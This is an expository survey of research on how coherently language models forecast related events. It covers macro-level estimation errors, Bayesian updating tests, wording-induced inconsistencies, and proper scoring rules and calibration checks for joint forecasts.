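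Earlier work had found related problems. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, reported that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 on survey questions did not hold across levels of demographic detail. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, ran a weaker test that needs no weights. They asked models how harmful a false or disputed claim was from the point of view of men, women and people on average. A weighted average lies between the values it combines, so if men rate a claim 2 out of 6 and women rate it 4, the overall average cannot be 5.

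Neumann and colleagues reported results for 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the "average" question. In only 12 combinations, the model met the standard of placing the average between men and women on at least 80% of claims. This standard is hard to meet when a model barely distinguishes the two groups, because the permitted range is tiny. On claims about abortion, GPT-5-mini's simulated men and women differed by an average of only 0.10 points, so small random variations could easily have put its "average" answer outside the range.

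### Do the models know about the groups?

A model can produce a better rebuilt total without knowing how groups differ. If it gave every group a figure close to the true national average, the rebuilt total would be very accurate. *Population Fidelity* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. Across 164 combinations of models and test settings, the median score was 0.832 for accuracy on individual groups but 0.060 for recovering the pattern of differences between them. In 157 of the 164, giving every group the survey's overall average scored at least as well on accuracy as the model did. Wolf and colleagues ran different tests, so some models may know more about the groups in their surveys.

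Asking about several groups also averages several answers, which can reduce error even if the model has no special knowledge of the groups. If its estimates for 16 equally large groups are each off by about ten percentage points, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points. Shared errors, such as a tendency to overstate support in every group, do not cancel.

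Shah and colleagues' population estimates help to test that explanation, because census counts give exact answers at every level. The American census divides each county into *tracts* and each tract into *block groups*. The population of a tract is the sum over its block groups, so no weights are needed. In the larger of their two studies, Shah and colleagues asked three OpenAI models about 300 tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and the 964 block groups inside them. The sum of a model's block-group estimates typically differed from its own tract estimate by 16% to 29%. Variation between runs would have explained at most 6% to 11%.

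The sum was more accurate than the direct estimate. On a held-out half of the tracts, GPT-6.1 Sol's typical error in population was about 20% for the direct estimate and about 14% for the sum. Asking the tract question 12 times and averaging the answers gave almost no improvement, so the sum's advantage did not come from averaging out random variation. Splitting the tract also tells the researcher how many block groups it has, which is a clue to its size. A rule that used only this number and the model's estimate for the county was less accurate than the sum, so the block-group estimates added information. Shah and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, but the sum was more accurate than the direct estimate for all three models, on both population and housing.

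They attribute the incoherence to *shrinkage*, a pull of each estimate towards the typical size for that type of area. Like the pull towards one half in the Bayesian Sampler, shrinkage is a sensible response to uncertainty. But Cook County has about three block groups per tract, so typical block-group estimates add up to a typical tract estimate only when the tract has about three block groups. Roughly as expected, the models' block-group estimates summed to less than their own tract estimates for tracts with one or two block groups, and to 24% to 44% more for tracts with six or seven.

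The clearest case is a tract that contains a single block group. The two cover the same land and residents, so by the law of total probability their estimates should be equal. The models' estimates were still 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the area a block group rather than a tract.

Shrinkage of this kind can't by itself explain the macro fallacy when the estimate is a percentage. If a model moved every estimate, for the groups and for the whole population, a fifth of the way towards 50%, the weighted average of the group estimates would move as much as the direct estimate, and the two would still agree. The macro fallacy occurs only if the model treats the whole population differently from its parts. It is still unclear why models do this, but they may be estimating for one typical person when asked about everyone.

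### Which route to trust

Potash's results give little reason to prefer the rebuilt answer, while Wolf and colleagues' results often favour it. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ in ways that affect the errors in both the direct and the rebuilt answers.

In Potash's items, the model had to estimate the weights as well as the conditional probabilities, and errors could cancel across only two or three cases. In the example at the start of this section, an error of 0.1 in P(z) moves the rebuilt answer by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05, before counting any errors in the conditional probabilities. The direct question also came with all the records needed to answer it. A question about a whole population gives the model much less information, and a finer description of each group may help it use relevant knowledge. Population shares are also often available from a census, so the model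 doesn't have to guess them.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found both outcomes in one experiment comparing Jev, the probability model described earlier, with Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters. Each system chose directly among 150 specific labels for 1,000 customer requests. In separate questions, it gave probabilities for ten broad categories and for the labels within each category. Joy used these to rebuild the probabilities of all 150 labels. Using the rebuilt probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. Jev's accuracy also fell and Laya's also rose on two other sets of texts.

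Jev's losses came largely from the broad categories. When one customer asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev chose among all 150 labels and gave the correct one, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. The data set files that label under banking, but when asked for the broad category, Jev favoured "utility" and gave banking zero, so the rebuilt probability of the correct label was also zero. Jev's reading of the category was reasonable, but its weights did not fit how the data set defined the cases. Laya's problem was that its direct choice changed about 60% of the time when Joy listed the same 150 labels in a different order. The shorter lists may have been easier for it to handle.

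For a planner, splitting a forecast into scenarios is most likely to help when the scenarios are clearly defined, their probabilities are known from another source, and the model has specific information about each. It can make the forecast worse when the model has to guess how likely each scenario is. A large gap between the model's overall estimate and the one built from scenarios is a good reason to distrust both, but choosing between them requires testing that model on similar questions with known answers.

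## Do models revise related forecasts correctly when they learn something new?

When a planner learns which of their scenarios came true, every forecast that depends on it has to change. In the earlier example, news of a recession (R) should raise the probability of a market fall (M) from 0.40 to 0.83, and news that no recession came should lower it to 0.21. Ben, who treated the two events as independent, would stay at 0.40 either way. The size of a revision therefore shows how much dependence a forecaster's probabilities imply.

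*Bayes' rule* gives the correct revision. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds after the news = odds before × P(news given the event) / P(news given no event)

The odds of a market fall start at 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. A recession has a probability of 0.625 given a market fall and 0.083 given none. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, here 7.5. Learning that there is a recession multiplies the odds by this ratio, which gives new odds of 5, or a probability of 0.83. Weaker evidence, such as one bad employment report, has a ratio closer to 1 and moves the forecast less.

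### Why a coherent forecast has no expected drift

Before the news arrives, there is a 0.30 chance that the forecast probability of a market fall will rise by 0.433 and a 0.70 chance that it will drop by 0.186. Each change multiplied by its chance is 0.13, so the two cancel and the average forecast after the news is still 0.40, as the law of total probability requires. The 0.13 is also the difference between the joint probability, 0.25, and the independence baseline, 0.12.

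The same reasoning applies to any news. If a forecaster expects their probability next month to average 0.45, it should already be 0.45 today. Statisticians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a *martingale*. Rises and falls need not be equally likely. In this example, a fall is more than twice as likely as a rise, but the rise would be larger.

This average uses the forecaster's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose someone agrees with the table about how recessions affect markets but gives a recession a probability of only 0.10. Her forecast for a market fall is then 0.28, which is coherent. If recessions actually happen 30% of the time, her forecasts will drift upwards to an average of 0.40 after the news. Predictable drift across many real questions can therefore come from bad starting forecasts as well as from bad revisions.

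### Observing an event and bringing it about

"How likely is a recession if the central bank cuts interest rates?" can mean two things. One is how likely a recession is when someone *observes* a cut, which is an ordinary conditional probability. The other is how likely a recession would be if someone *brought about* a cut, whatever the state of the economy. The answers differ because central banks tend to cut rates when the economy is already weak.

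In an invented example, the economy has a 30% chance of being weak. The central bank has an 80% chance of cutting rates if the economy is weak and a 10% chance if it is strong. The chances of a recession are as follows.

| | With a cut | Without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Strong economy | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A cut makes a recession less likely in both rows. But 77% of cuts happen in weak economies, so the probability of a recession is 0.40 after an observed cut and only 0.15 when the bank is seen leaving rates alone. If a government forced a cut regardless of conditions, the economy would be weak only 30% of the time, and the probability of a recession would be 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.19. Preventing a cut would raise it to 0.28. A model that answered a policy question with the observed figures would advise against a cut that helps. DeepSeek made this kind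 of mistake on the battery question in Potash's test.

The forecast a model gives after learning of the cut is a third quantity. It can reasonably differ from the earlier conditional probability, because a model that reads real news also learns the size of the cut and the bank's reasons. If the model learns only that the cut happened, though, a different answer exposes it to a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose a model puts the probability of a market fall at 0.83 given a recession, but would put it at only 0.60 after learning that a recession had happened. A bettor sells the model a ticket that pays $1 if the market falls. The ticket sells for 83 cents, refundable if no recession comes, and the bettor buys it back for 60 cents if one does. The bettor also sells the model, for 3 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents in a recession. In total, the bettor makes 16 cents if there is a recession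 and 3 cents if there isn't.

A tester can find out how a model would revise its forecast by putting the news in the prompt, whereas someone betting against a person would have to guess that person's revised forecast.

Asking a model to suppose a condition is a safer way to get a conditional probability than asking it to rate an "if" sentence. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested four open models on 144 conditional statements. In one prompt, the models had to suppose that Mark is wearing socks and then judge whether his TV will be working. In others, they rated how probable or acceptable the whole "if" sentence was. Ratings of the whole sentence rose with the conditional probability, but they also depended on whether the first part was relevant to the second. After allowing for conditional probability, Qwen 2.5 72B rated sentences whose first part supported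 the second 0.30 higher, on a scale of 0 to 1, than sentences whose first part was irrelevant to the second.

### Working out conditionals from a full table

The easiest test of conditional probability gives the model the whole joint distribution. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave six models the count for every combination of several variables and asked for the distribution of one variable given the value of another. In the recession table, this would mean dividing each entry in the recession row by the row's total of 0.30. The error below is the share of probability that a model assigned to the wrong outcomes, averaged over 100 prompts.

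| Model | Error with 12 combinations | Error with 54 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.009 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.038 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.077 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.089 | 0.198 |

When asked for the joint probabilities themselves, every model had an average error of 0.02 or less. So the models could read the table, but the smaller ones often failed to select the right part of it and rescale those probabilities. One worked example in the prompt substantially reduced these errors.

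The two best models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, almost always identified the most common combination when given the counts. When they were given a list of raw observations instead, their accuracy fell steeply as the number of combinations and the length of the list grew. GPT-4.1-mini recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy when it could write code to do the counting.

### Updating with and without reasoning

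Newer models can apply Bayes' rule very accurately if they have room to calculate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses an invented world in which a model has to identify one of eight proteins. The prompt gives each protein's starting probability and exact statistics for how it behaves in six experiments. Results then arrive one at a time, and the correct probabilities after each result are known.

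In a smaller example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement practically ruled out two of them and was about 29 times as probable under one of the remaining two as under the other. The correct probabilities for those two were 0.967 and 0.033. When Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, had to answer immediately, it gave 0.643 and 0.357, which favoured the right protein but by much too little. With reasoning enabled, it gave the exact answer.

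The same contrast appeared in the main test. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal.

A harder version has no formula for the answer and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need but had no way to run code, so it described a simulation it had not run and assigned a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it assigned zero to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 0.162 and 0.261. Zero is an especially harmful error because Bayes' rule multiplies the current odds, so no later evidence can raise the probability above zero.

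### Do models move too little or too much?

Forecasts of real events are harder because nobody supplies the likelihood ratio. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) assembled 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news articles. They asked six small open models for a forecast before and after each article, and compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. They conclude that the models often revise their forecasts in the right direction but by too little.

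The models did worse on the direction of revisions. Their stated forecasts moved the same way as the crowd's (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases, and guessing among the three would be right a third of the time. The models answered on a ten-point scale, so their answers might not have shown a small but sensible revision. When the researchers asked directly which way the forecast should go, the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd 47% and 49% of the time. They agreed less often when given all the articles since the first forecast instead of only the latest.

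The evidence on the size of revisions is also hard to interpret. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos rescale the crowd's probabilities so that a move from 0.60 to 0.90 counts as only about 0.13. An automatic search also selected the article, so the crowd may have been reacting to something else.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared each of seven models with itself, so they needed no human reference. They showed the model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how probable the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second answer should have been. The squared gap between the calculated and actual answers averaged 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 to 0.25 for the others, equivalent to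 gaps of about 0.24 and 0.33 to 0.50.

Six of the seven models, all but GPT-4o, predicted the real diagnosis worse after seeing all the measurements than after seeing only some. For the same six, the calculated probability predicted the diagnosis better than the model's actual second answer, so the fault was probably in the revision. But the prompts required a one-letter answer, and Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that models revise much better when they can reason first.

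When models estimate the probability of heads from a series of coin flips, some update too little and others too much. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and read their probability of heads after each flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so two heads in eight flips give 0.30. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.50, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. Smaller models also gave noticeably different answers when they received the same flips in one prompt instead of one at a time.

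Another of their tests, closer to the problem of related events, showed models a person's ratings of 50 films. The models had to infer which of four types of viewer the person was, then predict the person's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A model can therefore draw the right conclusion from new information and still fail to use it in a related forecast.

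Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* found that, in poker, Llama-3.1-70B made too little use of opponents' actions as evidence about their cards. The seven models tested in *AGM-Bench* kept relying on information that the prompt had withdrawn, and they also gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) concluded that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. This may still be compatible with the overshooting in the coin test, because the paper measured a correlation, which can be high when a model updates more on stronger evidence, even if every update is twice as large as it should be. The paper also tested models before they were trained to be assistants, whereas the coin test used models that had already had that training.

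The direction of the error therefore depends on the model and the task, and no single correction, such as doubling every revision, would work in every case.

### Changes that come from wording alone

A change in a forecast after news is informative only if it is larger than the change that rewording the question would cause. Filbry and colleagues tested this with ForecastBench questions, using ten sets for each of three rules described earlier, on rewording, ordering (here between looser and stricter thresholds) and complements. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three rules when it answered in separate chats.

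| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | At least 1,000 deaths in conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | Death toll reaches four figures: 10% |
| Ordering | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% |
| Complement | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |

Gemini, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B broke most of the rules in more than half of the sets. When each model could see its earlier answers in a single chat, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10% and Gemma broke a rule in only one set of 30.

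Readers can infer little from these rates about the size of the errors, because any difference counted and some would have arisen by chance. Each ordering set had six thresholds, which gives 15 pairs that could be out of order. One pair of "equivalent" questions was also not equivalent, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But the India and Pakistan example is serious, because an analyst would treat a news report that moved the forecast from 3% to 10% as strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.6.

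### Drift during a model's own reasoning

The averaging property provides a test that needs neither outcomes nor a correct likelihood ratio. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a separate model read each step of a model's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported an answer. They then fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

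The slope M is zero if the starting belief does not predict the change. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, so updates tend to strengthen the model's initial view.

When the models reasoned step by step, the slope M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from a Reddit forum. At 0.037, a belief of 0.80 gains about 0.02 more per step than a belief of 0.20, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the slopes differed clearly from zero.

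Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive slopes, because a starting belief rated too high by accident tends to be followed by a lower rating, which would make M negative. Starting forecasts that are too cautious could explain them. If events that a model first puts at 0.60 happen 80% of the time, good reasoning will predictably raise those forecasts. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because set-ups with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores.

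The study suggests that the starting point matters when measuring a revision, but it followed reasoning without new evidence, so it does not show how models respond to news. Smolin and Wilder also found that models' inferred beliefs change meaningfully as they reason. Comparing a quick forecast before the news with a reasoned one afterwards would mix the effects of the news and the reasoning, so a fair test lets the model reason both times.

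### When breaking Bayes' rule improves the forecast

A model can revise a forecast exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still end up with a bad one. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having models take evidence into account in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Some produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, while others followed a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the task. They conclude that the models' probabilities don't match the world, so combining them correctly gives the wrong answer.

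Ben, for example, gives a recession the same probability with or without a market fall. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and under Bayes' rule his probability of a market fall should stay at 0.40 when a recession comes. A forecaster with the same probabilities and a crude habit of raising market risks after bad news might move to 0.60. That revision is inconsistent with the forecaster's own probabilities, but it is much closer to 0.83 than Ben's 0.40 is.

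## How should a forecast of several events together be scored?

Ana and Ben, the forecasters from the recession example, get identical scores on single events because they differ only in their joint probability. Averaging over more single events therefore cannot show that Ben is wrong to treat a recession and a market fall as independent. The same problem arises in machine learning, where Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Neural Testbed* that several ways of training neural networks performed almost equally well on single predictions but very differently on ten predictions taken together.

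### Scoring the whole table

A tester can tell Ana from Ben by scoring the probabilities they give to the four combinations of the two events, which are the four numbers ForecastBench requires. A forecast's *log score* is the negative logarithm of its probability for the combination that occurred. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Ana's probabilities are again the true ones.

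| What happens | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Ana's log score | Ben's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.12 | 1.39 | 2.12 |
| Recession only | 0.05 | 0.18 | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Market fall only | 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Average, weighted by true probability | | | 1.110 | 1.284 |

Ben scores better than Ana when exactly one of the events happens, which is 20% of the time. He scores worse the rest of the time, and on average he loses 0.174 nats by assuming independence.

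That loss has a name in information theory. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the expected cost of a wrong forecast under the log score is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth:

Σ P(cell) × log( P(cell) / forecast probability of the cell)

When the forecast is the product of the correct marginals, as Ben's is, this sum is the *mutual information* of the two events. It measures how much learning about one event reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only if they are independent. Mutual information is therefore the exact extra loss from using the independence baseline when the marginals are right. Errors in either marginal add to that loss.

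The Brier score also extends to the whole table, as the sum over the four cells of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the cell that occurred and 0 for the others. Errors in the forecast probabilities worsen the expected score, increasing it by the sum of their squares. Each of Ben's cells is off by 0.13, so his expected score rises by 4 × 0.13², or about 0.068.

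The log score and the Brier score can rank errors very differently. A forecaster who believes that every recession brings a market fall might give the joint event a probability of 0.30. Each cell of this forecast is off by only 0.05, so the Brier loss is 0.01, much less than Ben's. But the forecast gives zero probability to a recession without a market fall, which happens 5% of the time, so the expected log score is infinite. A tester who uses the log score therefore needs a rule for forecasts of zero.

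Carla's answers imply a probability of −0.05 for the same cell, and a negative number has no logarithm. The Brier formula still gives her an expected loss of 0.04, which is also better than Ben's. A tester should decide before seeing the results whether to score incoherent answers as they stand, adjust them first, or exclude them.

### When there are too many combinations to list

A table for n yes-or-no events has 2ⁿ cells, so ten events need 1,024 probabilities. Forecasters usually submit samples or a model of how the events depend on one another instead.

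A *sample* is one simulated future that gives the outcome of every event. If 2,500 of a forecaster's 10,000 samples contain both a recession and a market fall, the joint probability is 0.25. Probabilities calculated this way are always coherent.

Forecasters often model dependence with a *copula*, a function that joins the marginal distributions into a joint distribution. This lets them estimate the marginals and the dependence separately. A *Gaussian copula*, for example, keeps the marginals as they are and takes its dependence from a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables.

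The log score is hard to use when a forecast is given as samples. With twenty events, 10,000 samples will miss most of the possible combinations. If the combination that occurs is missing, its estimated probability is zero and the score is infinite. Forecasters of weather, energy and finance therefore often use three other scores. Lower is better for all three. In the formulas below, y is the list of outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is an average over such draws. The formulas also work for quantities such as wind speeds or share returns.

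The *energy score*, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, is

E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β, with β between 0 and 2, and usually 1

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The first term rewards forecasts whose samples lie close to the outcome. The second rewards spread, because otherwise forecasters would score best by putting every sample at one central point. The energy score is *strictly proper*, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. For one yes-or-no event with β = 1, it is the Brier score. If β were 2, the energy score for several events would be the sum of their separate Brier scores, which ignores any dependence between them.

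Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) proposed the *variogram score* in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*:

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p )²

For every pair of variables, the variogram score compares the actual difference between them with the difference the forecast expected. The weights wᵢⱼ let the tester emphasise some pairs, and the differences are raised to the power p, usually 0.5 or 1. For yes-or-no events, the difference is 1 if exactly one of the pair happens and 0 otherwise, so p has no effect. The score then rewards an accurate probability that exactly one event happens. Ana puts that probability at 0.20 and Ben puts it at 0.46.

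The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so some wrong forecasts have the same expected score as the correct one. A forecaster who swapped Ana's probabilities for "both" and "neither" would give a recession a probability of 0.60 and a market fall 0.70, but would get the same variogram score as Ana because the probability of exactly one event would still be 0.20. For numerical quantities, adding the same amount to every forecast also leaves the score unchanged.

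The *Dawid-Sebastiani score* uses only the forecast's means, μ, and its covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together:

log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The first term penalises forecasts that spread their probability too widely. The second term measures how far the outcome is from the forecast means, allowing for the forecast correlations. If two shares are forecast to move together, a fall in both is less surprising than a fall in one and an equal rise in the other. Calculating the score from samples requires more samples than variables, because otherwise the covariance matrix cannot be inverted.

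This score is also proper but not strictly proper, since it ignores everything except means and covariances. These determine the full joint distribution of two yes-or-no events, but may not for three. Suppose A and B are the events that two independent fair coins land heads, and C happens when exactly one of them does. Every pair of events is independent, yet A, B and C can never all happen, whereas the independence baseline gives that outcome a probability of 0.125. The Dawid-Sebastiani score and the variogram score both give the baseline the same score as the true distribution. The energy score and the log score distinguish between the two.

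### How well do the scores detect wrong correlations?

Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution does best on average, but the difference may be too small to notice in a realistic amount of data. Scheuerer and Hamill developed the variogram score because they considered the energy score weak at detecting wrong correlations. The variogram score was distinctly better at detecting them in their simulations and in a case study of wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado.

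The energy score has a poor reputation partly because people judge scores by percentage changes. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) repeated an influential experiment with two normally distributed variables. When the true correlation was −0.8, forecasting 0.3 instead made the energy score only about 5% worse, compared with about 25% for the variogram score and about 175% for the Dawid-Sebastiani score.

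Ziel and Berk argue that these percentages do not show how well a score can identify the better forecast, because that also depends on how much the score varies from case to case. The recession example supports their argument.

| Score | Ana's average | Ben's average | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (β = 1) | 0.365 | 0.385 | 5% |
| Brier, whole table | 0.610 | 0.678 | 11% |
| Log, whole table | 1.110 | 1.284 | 16% |
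| Variogram (counting the pair once) | 0.160 | 0.228 | 42% |

Whatever happens to the economy, the difference between Ben's and Ana's variogram scores is 3.4 times the difference between their energy scores. So although the variogram score looks eight times as sensitive, we would draw the same conclusion, with the same confidence, from either score on any set of results. The same is true of the Brier score for the whole table, because its differences are identical to those of the variogram score.

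Ziel and Berk instead compared forecasts with the *Diebold-Mariano test*, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error. With 512 observed pairs and a true correlation of 0, the test statistic for the energy score was about 4 or more when the forecast correlation was at most −0.5 or at least 0.4. A value that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, and they concluded that the energy score detects errors in dependence comparatively well.

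That conclusion is harder to defend when there are many variables and few outcomes. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*. They made each forecasting error just large enough for the log score to detect it 80% of the time from 30 observed outcomes, then measured how often the other scores detected it. The table averages the results over different numbers of variables, using the most favourable number of samples. A score that could not detect errors would still appear to detect one 5% of the time.

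| Error in the forecast | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a positive correlation between all variables | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Omits correlations within separate pairs | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| All means too high | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Omits one component of a mixture of distributions | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to detect missing correlations as well as the log score does. The Dawid-Sebastiani score did better, partly because the data in those tests were normally distributed, which makes it equivalent to the log score. It lost this advantage on the mixtures.

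Larger errors are easier to find. Marcotte and colleagues also fitted a model to data from solar power plants and then removed all the correlations from its forecasts. The energy, variogram and log scores all detected this every time from 30 outcomes, while an average of single-variable scores did no better than chance. When they instead added a constant to every forecast, that average detected the error every time and the variogram score did no better than chance.

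Tests on financial data support the variogram score more strongly. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021), Alexander, Coulon and colleagues compared four scores across several data sets and competing models. The energy score was generally worse than the others at separating the models, and the variogram score with p = 0.5 seemed best in most settings. With p = 2, the variogram score sometimes appeared to separate the models strongly but often failed to identify the correct one.

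No single score reliably detects every kind of error. *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several, each aimed at a feature the tester can interpret. For a handful of yes-or-no events, the simplest choice is the log or Brier score on the whole table of joint probabilities. For a larger set, a tester could combine the energy score with Brier scores for the individual events and for the joint events that matter most to a plan. A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper, so combining them does not reward dishonest forecasts.

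### Checking calibration for several events

A score can rank two forecasters without showing what either gets wrong. For a single kind of joint event, an ordinary calibration check is enough to show the error. In the earlier example, this means comparing the 120 joint occurrences that Ben's forecasts implied with the 250 that happened.

Meteorologists use *rank histograms* to check forecasts made of samples. Suppose a forecast for tomorrow's temperature consists of nine samples. The actual temperature can be ranked among them from 1 to 10, and if the forecast is calibrated, each rank is equally likely. Over many days, a histogram of these ranks should be flat. A U shape means the actual temperature is too often above or below nearly all the samples, so the samples have too little spread. A hump in the middle means they have too much spread, and a slope means the forecasts are consistently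 too high or too low.

The combined outcomes of several events have no natural ranking, so the tester first has to reduce each sample, and the actual outcome, to a single number. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) presented an early general version of this method. In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) show that the tester can choose from a wide range of functions to produce this number, and recommend simple ones with a clear meaning.

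For yes-or-no events, a useful choice is the number that happen. Ana and Ben both expect 0.70 events on average, but they assign different probabilities to the possible totals.

| Number of events | True probability | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

If Ben submits many samples and the tester breaks ties at random, the outcome will fall in the top 12% of the ranks 25% of the time, in the bottom 42% of the ranks 55% of the time, and in the 46% between them only 20% of the time. A histogram of the ranks will therefore look like a lopsided U. Someone who underestimates how strongly events go together will underestimate how often many of them happen at once and how often none do. Allen and colleagues describe a similar check for weather maps that uses the share of locations where a forecast exceeds some threshold.

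Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013) proposed two other functions for problems with many variables in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*. One averages a sample's rank over all the variables, and the other measures how central the sample is among the rest. Allen and colleagues tested these and several other functions on 10,000 simulated forecasts of ten variables. None of the older functions could distinguish all the errors in means, spread and correlation. One based on the energy score gave a histogram of nearly the same shape whatever the error was.

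Allen and colleagues also designed a function specifically to assess dependence. It compares the differences between neighbouring variables with the overall variation in the sample. In their simulations, it distinguished forecasts with too much correlation from those with too little. The function assumes that the variables have a meaningful order, such as successive days. A recession, an election and a drought have no meaningful order, so the number of events that occur or the probability of a particular combination is easier to interpret.

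A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is calibrated. If a model overstates the dependence between economic events and understates it between political ones, the two errors can cancel when a tester pools the results. A separate histogram for each subject would reveal the errors, but each would contain fewer outcomes.

### Each set of events has only one outcome

A forecaster may give a thousand probabilities for the combinations of ten events, but only one of those combinations will happen. In the recession example, a tester using the log score for the whole table would need about 60 independent cases to have an 80% chance of showing that Ana was better than Ben, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A tester who scored only whether both events happened would need about 230, because a "no" does not distinguish between the other three combinations.

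Weaker dependence is much harder to detect. If the correlation between recessions and market falls were 0.1 instead of 0.58, ignoring it would worsen the score by only about 0.005 nats, and the tester would need roughly 2,500 cases to detect the difference. Published comparisons of forecasting models often use far fewer. Marcotte and colleagues list common benchmarks that have 240 to 60,000 variables but that researchers had evaluated on only 5 to 57 outcomes.

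The number of questions also overstates the amount of evidence when the questions share a cause. For example, one global crisis could settle most of thirty pairs of questions about recessions and share prices in thirty countries next year. Suppose 100 pairs of questions fall into ten groups of ten, and within each group the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average difference is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for independent pairs, so the 100 pairs provide about as much evidence as 18 independent pairs.

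One remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*. The tester repeatedly draws whole groups of related questions at random, with replacement, recalculates the average difference each time, and uses the variation in those averages to measure uncertainty. This works poorly with only a few groups, and the tester has to know which questions belong together. The Diebold-Mariano test can allow for links between successive forecasts, but its standard form assumes that the average difference in score and the strength of those links stay the same over time.

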